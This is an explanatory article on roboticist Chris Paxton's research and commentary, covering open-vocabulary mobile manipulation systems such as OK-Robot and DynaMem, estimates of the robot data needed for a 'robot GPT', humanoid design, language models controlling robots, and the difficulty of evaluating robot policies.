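Paxton and Jay Vakil of Meta next worked with Peiqi Liu, Yaswanth Orru, Mahi Shafiullah and Lerrel Pinto of New York University. Shafiullah, Paxton, Pinto and others had earlier written *CLIP-Fields* (2022; listed in dblp), on giving a robot a map it can search with words. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru et al., 2024) combined such a map with other ready-made models into a complete robot for picking things up and dropping them off. The team did no training of its own.

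First, somebody films the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. The software runs an object detector, OWL-ViT, on every frame and traces the outline of each object. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, then turns each object into a vector, a list of numbers. A picture of a cup and the word "cup" get similar vectors. The software divides the room into five-centimeter cubes, called voxels, and stores in each one the average vector of whatever the camera saw there. When a user asks for an object, the robot looks for the voxel v whose vector f_v best matches the vector f_q of the request:

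v* = argmax_v (f_v · f_q)

The robot has to stop close enough to reach the object but leave room for the arm to move. The software therefore scores every possible standing position by its distance from the object, with penalties for being too close to the object or to an obstacle, and plans a path to the best one.

Once there, the robot takes a new picture. AnyGrasp, a network trained on a large collection of grasps, proposes gripper positions for everything in view. Another model outlines the requested object, and the software discards every grasp that falls outside the outline. It ranks the rest by

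S − θ⁴/10

where S is AnyGrasp's score and θ is the tilt of the grasp away from horizontal. Horizontal grasps suffer less if the camera and arm are slightly misaligned, which happened when the researchers carried the robot from home to home. Finally, the robot finds the destination in the same way and lets go of the object 20 centimeters above it.

The team tested the robot in ten homes, running 171 trials. It succeeded 58.5% of the time in rooms as they were. In two further rounds, the researchers cleared away clutter, moved objects to accessible places and excluded ambiguous ones, and success rose to 82.4%.

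The three most common causes of failure were finding the wrong object on the map (9.3% of trials), an awkward grasp from AnyGrasp (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). The map was sensitive to wording, so "grey eyeglass box" worked but "grey eye glass box" did not. AnyGrasp worked from a single view and was not designed for Stretch's gripper. It had trouble with flat things such as books and chocolate bars, and transparent objects confused the depth camera. A full bottle of dish soap was too heavy for the extended arm, which can lift only one kilogram.

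Liu and colleagues say OK-Robot performed nearly 1.8 times as well as earlier work. That comparison uses UniTeam's 33% success rate, which was one success in three runs. UniTeam's robot also had to explore the apartment by itself, whereas OK-Robot started with a scan. OK-Robot's results in ten homes are much better evidence of its performance than that ratio.

### Hello Robot and a map that changes

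In 2024 Paxton joined Hello Robot to lead its embodied AI work, and continued to work on OVMM with the New York group. OK-Robot did not update its map after the scan, so if somebody moved a cup, the robot went to the cup's old location. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave Stretch a map that the robot builds and corrects as it drives around.

Each voxel now also records when the robot last saw it and in which image. Adding a new object is straightforward, but the robot also has to notice when something has gone. It compares the distance d from the camera to a stored voxel with the distance D that the camera now measures in the same direction. Apart from a small margin for error, it deletes the voxel if

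0 < d < min(2 m, D)

If the map has a cup one meter away but the camera now sees a wall 1.5 meters away in that direction, the robot deletes the cup from the map. The cup would block the view of the wall if it were still there. The robot ignores anything beyond two meters because the depth camera is too noisy at that range.

OK-Robot always went to the best match, even if that was a blue cup when the user had asked for a red one. DynaMem first finds the latest image of the best match and runs a detector on that image. If the detector doesn't find the object, the robot explores. It can prioritize places it hasn't seen for a long time or that resemble the request. On the way, it stops after about a meter to update the map and plan again.

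The researchers compared the two systems in a kitchen, a game room and a meeting room, rearranging each room three times. DynaMem completed 70% of 30 requests, compared with 30% for OK-Robot. OK-Robot failed to find a moved object in 53.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. Both used the same grasping method, so the difference probably came from their maps, although a test with so many moved objects was bound to put OK-Robot's fixed map at a disadvantage.

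In two real apartments, DynaMem succeeded in 9 of 17 trials. Four of the eight failures were in navigation, three in handling the object and one in placing it.

The team also tested the map without a robot, on recordings from nine changing environments. Matching vectors found the right object 70.6% of the time. The rate was 67.8% when the map kept old voxels and 59.2% when the detector did not check the match. The most accurate version passed the map's three best images to a multimodal language model and reached 74.5%. Five people given the same task averaged 81.9%.

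### Questions and table settings

Hello Robot's open-source software for such work is called Stretch AI. *GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024), which Paxton co-authored, used it for a robot that explores a home to answer questions, such as how many chairs are at the dining table. The robot builds a graph of rooms and objects as it explores and keeps the pictures most relevant to the question. A vision-language model uses both to decide where to look next and when it is confident in the answer. With GPT-4o as the model, the system answered 63.5% of questions correctly in one simulated benchmark, compared with 45.7% without the graph and 13.6% without the pictures. The researchers also tried it on a Stretch robot in two homes.

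LLM-GROP, a project with the State University of New York at Binghamton, began while Paxton was at Meta. In *Task and Motion Planning with Large Language Models for Object Rearrangement*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked a language model where a fork normally goes and how many centimeters it should be from the plate, whereas StructFormer had learned from examples where to put things. The system uses hand-written logical rules to reject contradictory answers, and a planner to work out the order of the actions and where the robot should stand. The extended version, *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), reports success in 84.4% of trials on a real robot, though people who judged the robot's work rated it below an experienced waiter's.

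### The case for modular systems, and its limits

Like Paxton's doctoral systems, all of these robots are modular. Liu and colleagues argue in *DynaMem* that modular systems work better in real homes because they can use each new vision or language model without further training. The parts are also easy to compare. When the OK-Robot team swapped grasping methods in three laboratory rooms, AnyGrasp did almost 50% better than the runner-up, HomeRobot's simple top-down rule, which beat two other learned models.

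The weakness of a modular system is that one failed module spoils the whole task. In *OK-Robot*, Liu and colleagues call this "multiplicative error accumulation" and note that modules that each work 80% of the time can still leave the robot with a success rate below 60%. OK-Robot had no way to notice a failure and try again. They wanted better error detection, a grasp planner that takes the robot's body into account, and a robot that asks the user which object they mean. In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra and colleagues had already listed another future step, baselines that learn the task end to end.

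## Agility Robotics and public commentary on robot learning, 2025–2026

In 2025 Paxton moved from Hello Robot to Agility Robotics, going from wheeled robots for homes to legged robots for warehouses. The month is unclear because Paxton's website still listed Hello Robot as the current job that September but may have been out of date. In February 2026 Paxton gave a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *How Close Are We To Generalist Humanoid Robots?* The speaker biography for the talk says that Paxton "leads AI innovation" at Agility, which may not mean running all of the company's AI work.

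Agility grew out of a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University in 2015. It makes Digit, a two-legged robot with arms. At a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO, Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes from mobile robots to conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The company unveiled a new model, Digit 5, in September 2026. The new model ducks down when it detects people, as Pearl (2026) describes in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*. It can carry 50 pounds, and Agility plans to put it on general sale in 2027, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*. Agility's shares began trading on November 5, 2026, after a merger with a shell company. The deal and related financing raised about $465 million, including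 $201 million from a group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to Rojas (2026) in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*.

### A newsletter and a podcast

By then many people in robotics knew Paxton as a commentator. Paxton posts often on X and writes longer pieces for the Substack newsletter *It Can Think*. On the podcast *RoboPapers*, Paxton and Michael Cho ask researchers to explain their own papers, and the roboticist Jiafei Duan sometimes fills in for one of the hosts. The newsletter and podcast were both running by mid-2025. The podcast probably began around the start of that year, since Paxton's February 2026 talk drew on "a year of discussions with researchers". It reached episode 61 on February 4, 2026, and episode 114 by early November.

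### Why cheap data changed Paxton's mind

In May 2025 the robotics conference ICRA, held in Atlanta, ended with a debate on whether data is enough to solve robotics. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley organized it, and the speakers included Russ Tedrake of the Toyota Research Institute and Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL. One dispute was about whether roboticists would understand a robot that works because it learned from enough examples. They may end up studying it from the outside, as biologists study animals.

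In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a newsletter post about the debate, Paxton wrote, "Data, I think, is going to solve robotics. Eventually." He gives the most credit to two projects, ALOHA and UMI. ALOHA, by Tony Zhao and colleagues, is a set of cheap robot arms for recording demonstrations by teleoperation, or remote control. A person moves one pair of arms, and a second pair copies the movement. With UMI, by Cheng Chi and colleagues, people record demonstrations without a robot, using a handheld gripper with a camera on it. A robot then learns from the recordings.

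Paxton ranks these above Diffusion Policy, a method that greatly improved imitation learning, because it still left researchers recording demonstrations on a heavy $30,000 arm, the Franka Panda, which Paxton had used at NVIDIA. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs only slightly more. The kit is less precise, but people can take it to new places and try new tasks, and Paxton thinks robot learning lacked that variety.

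In the post, Paxton criticizes SayCan, an earlier approach in which a Google language model chose the robot's next action from a list of ready-made skills. The skills worked only in certain settings and did not combine well, and the robot drove to hard-coded locations. "Basically, the thing barely worked," Paxton writes. The language model could choose a sensible action, but that did not make the robot better at carrying it out. Paxton admits to following the trend of using GPT on every robotics problem; LLM-GROP, the table-setting project, was one example.

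Vision-language-action models (VLAs) address this by learning the movements as well. The term comes from Google's RT-2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, RT-2 could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot data. The model had learned what she looked like from the internet and how to move objects from robot recordings.

In the newer VLAs that Paxton describes, a vision-language model first processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network, usually similar to the diffusion model in StructDiffusion, then generates a short stretch of movement that fits the first network's output. Basic behavioral cloning predicts one action at a time, but a VLA of this kind learns

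p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ | images, instruction)

where aₜ to aₜ₊ₖ are the next k + 1 movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new pictures and repeats the process. If the instruction is "put the cup in the sink", nobody has to specify that grasping comes before carrying, as a CoSTAR user would have done. The model has to pick up the order from its training data. That data can include web pictures with text, recordings of people and AI-generated video, as well as robot demonstrations.

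It is less clear how much general knowledge helps with movement. In March 2026, guests on *RoboPapers* presented VLM4VLA, a study that turned various vision-language models into vision-language-action models (VLAs) by adding the same small set of new parameters to each. Pretrained models consistently did better than models trained from scratch, but a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it would control a robot. The main weakness was in the models' vision, not their language.

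Paxton, who once firmly favored planning and modular methods, calls the new position "a pretty dramatic shift in my thinking". The shift is narrower than the post's title suggests, because Paxton still expects robot software to consist of modules. Paxton now expects engineers to train the modules together, and the boundaries between them to depend on the available data rather than a designer's idea of the task. Paxton also expects teleoperation data to run out, so that robots will eventually have to improve by practicing on their own. Someone still has to find, generate and select good data, which is hard even for companies that build language models.

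### Enough data for a "robot GPT"

How long would it take to collect that much data? In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, another 2025 post, Paxton takes Llama 2 as the yardstick, a language model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. A token is a small unit of data, for text often a word or part of one. Paxton assumes that a robot records ten camera frames a second and that each is worth one useful token, because successive frames are so alike. A single robot running day and night would then need

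2 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 10 per second ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 6,340 years

The post gives 6,377 robot-years, a slip that doesn't affect the rest of the estimate. No robot gathers useful data every second, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. The company Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours of data for its first model, π0. At Paxton's token rate, that equals 360 million tokens, or less than 0.02% of the target.

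Paxton then brings the number down with a fleet of 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for each robot-year, and ten years of human video:

70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

The last two divisions are doubtful because they are valid only if the benefits of simulation and video multiply. If a robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, that makes 21 years of data, not 100, and at that rate the fleet would need about 3.3 years.

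Even this treats an hour of simulation or video as equal to an hour on a real robot. Paxton took the ratios from papers that mixed different kinds of data. In one, researchers used ten real demonstrations of a task to produce 1,000 simulated ones, and Paxton cautiously cut that ratio of 100 to ten. Such a ratio gives the amount of simulated data in the mixture, which is not the same as the amount of real data it can replace. The answer depends heavily on how much the extra data is worth:

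| Value of simulation and video | Data per robot-year | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 70 years |
| One-tenth of robot data, added | 3 years | 23 years |
| Same as robot data, added | 21 years | 3.3 years |
| Multiplied, as in the post | 100 years | 0.7 years |

Paxton's pessimistic assumption that each camera frame yields only one useful token could skew the estimate just as much in the other direction. A model would split each frame into hundreds of tokens. If 100 of them were useful, the fleet would reach the target in 0.7 years without any simulation or video.

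Paxton calls the figures "made-up math" and cautions that the different kinds of data may not "stack". If the hard part of robotics is the physics of contact between the gripper and an object, robots may need far more real experience. He also cautions that the data must be varied. Factories already have more than four million robot arms, but most repeat one task in one place and so produce little useful data. By that standard, Digit's moving 100,000 totes would not produce much useful data for training a general-purpose robot either. A fleet with sufficiently varied work would cost around a billion dollars, and Paxton names Figure and Tesla as American humanoid companies that might afford it.

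A reader asked under the post whether each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens. Later work gives some reason to think it would not. DreamZero, which NVIDIA's Seonghyeon Ye explained on Paxton and Cho's podcast in March 2026, predicts a video of what will happen along with the robot's movements. It could adapt to a different robot with 30 minutes of data. Its performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by over 42% with 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, without accompanying movement data.

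Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, makes the more basic objection that such data lacks touch. People feel an object slip and tighten their grip before they see it move, but video of their hands does not record the pressure, no matter how many hours are collected. This objection makes Paxton's caveat about contact more specific. It is strongest for fine work with the fingers and matters less for lifting totes or moving cups, which robots can often do with cameras and a simple gripper. If Brooks is right, robots may still learn from human video what to do and in what order, but the data on how hard to squeeze will have to come from robots or people with touch sensors.

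### How human should a humanoid be?

In *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, written after Boston Dynamics showed a new version of its Atlas robot in January 2026, Paxton argues that a humanoid doesn't have to look human. Paxton also considers the case for building robots that resemble people if human video is a main source of data. Atlas has bowed legs, a round head like a lamp, and joints that can turn all the way around, while Figure's Figure 03 and 1X's home robot NEO closely imitate the human body. Paxton admires the engineering of both Atlas and Figure 03. Agility competes with these companies, and Paxton states that the opinions are personal.

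The post's case for legs is mostly about space. A wheeled robot needs a large base to carry heavy loads without tipping over, whereas a legged one can keep its balance in a narrow aisle. Stairs and rough ground rarely matter in a warehouse, because its owner can level the floor, as Amazon did for its wheeled robots. The legs don't need human proportions. Atlas's legs bend both ways and are interchangeable, and the robot uses only two types of actuator (the motor units that move its joints), which makes it cheaper to build. It can also reverse direction without turning its body around.

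Paxton disagrees with Elon Musk and others who argue that robots should have human bodies because they will use human tools. Paxton expects the tools to change instead, and predicts that within ten years warehouses will buy forklifts that drive themselves, so no humanoid will need to sit in one. Paxton is also skeptical of five-fingered hands, noting that dogs and whales have five finger bones too and do not manipulate anything with them. This shows that five fingers are inherited from a common ancestor, but it does not show that a robot would do as well with three.

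Paxton calls the argument for humanlike robots based on data "vastly better". A person can control a robot more easily if its body matches theirs, and there is a huge supply of video of people at work. Paxton replies that a robot may not need to look like the people in the video. When Physical Intelligence trained VLAs on human and robot data together, the models came to represent a task similarly whether a person or a robot performed it, although the robots were simple arms with two-finger grippers. Paxton concedes that the tasks required little dexterity. Atlas also can't learn to use joints that people don't have from human demonstrations alone. For that, Paxton looks to reinforcement learning, with human demonstrations as a starting point.

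People may also be more comfortable around a robot whose strength and movements are familiar. Paxton accepts that this matters for robots that live with people, but thinks people could learn what an unfamiliar machine can do.

### Language models take the lead

By late 2026, general-purpose language models were beating dedicated robot models on some tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one rating, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, leads with 2,051 points. The dedicated robot model π0 has about 1,250, so Astra's odds of outscoring it are about 100 to 1. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is second. The leading model's odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have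 doubled about every five weeks. Dedicated robot models have kept improving at the slower rate.

The leading models control the robot by writing code. Anthropic has tested this and other arrangements in simulation. A language model can choose each movement directly, write a Python program that turns sensor readings into movements, give instructions to a pretrained policy, or train a new policy. For direct control, the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated its answer, because otherwise the model would often have failed by being too slow.

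Speed is a serious problem outside simulation too. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace since September, the success rate would reach nine in ten within a year, at about three minutes and $12 a task. At the pace of the last two years, it would reach about one in four. The faster projection is based on only three months of data, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from attention to its index. The ranking is less open to doubt because the leader is so far ahead.

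These results weaken one argument for robot data, that a general robot has to wait for a robot dataset as large as Llama 2's training data. Models that learned mostly from text, code and images have made progress without one. The results also make Paxton's verdict on SayCan seem less final, because a coding agent can write a new controller and correct it when it fails, while SayCan's language model could only choose from a fixed list of weak skills.

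But robot data may be part of the reason for the jump. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its scores on coding tests would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes that the companies have been training their models specifically for robot use, though its public results cannot confirm this. If so, a capable general model may still need some robot data, but much less of it. A robot that has to catch a slipping box also can't wait for a language model to rewrite its program. A fast policy trained on robot data is still the obvious choice for such movements, and a language model could direct it.

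### Evaluation as the bottleneck

In the February 2026 talk, Paxton said that control of a humanoid's whole body was "increasingly solved", that companies could now scale up both data and hardware, and that VLAs and models that predict the future were making real progress. Paxton named evaluation as the biggest remaining challenge, because it was too hard to tell real advances from noise, and concluded that the field would ultimately have to rely on real-world deployments.

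Simulation is quicker, but Paxton has long been wary of it. In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, he explains that researchers can buy blocks to test stacking on a real robot, but in a simulator someone has to set the blocks' weight and friction and write a program that recognizes success. Even then, the simulation may lack sensor noise and get the contact between objects wrong. The HomeRobot competition had already shown how far simulated and real results can diverge.

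Newer simulators seem to predict real-world results better. PolaRiS, which its developers presented on *RoboPapers* in February 2026, builds a simulation from a short video of a real room. MolmoSpaces, the subject of a later episode, has more than 230,000 indoor environments, and its developers report a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results. That is strong evidence that a simulator can rank existing policies, but it may not rank future ones as well, because they may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics.

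On December 4, 2026, Paxton returned to the subject in *Robotics Evaluation Is Changing Fast*, arguing that better models are making new kinds of evaluation possible. The post opens with Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna telling a workshop on self-improving robots that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes a long time to get a clear signal once a model works fairly well.

A standard test needs about 90 runs of each robot to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 95% from 97% takes about 1,500 runs of each. At five minutes a run, that is 125 hours per robot for a single task.
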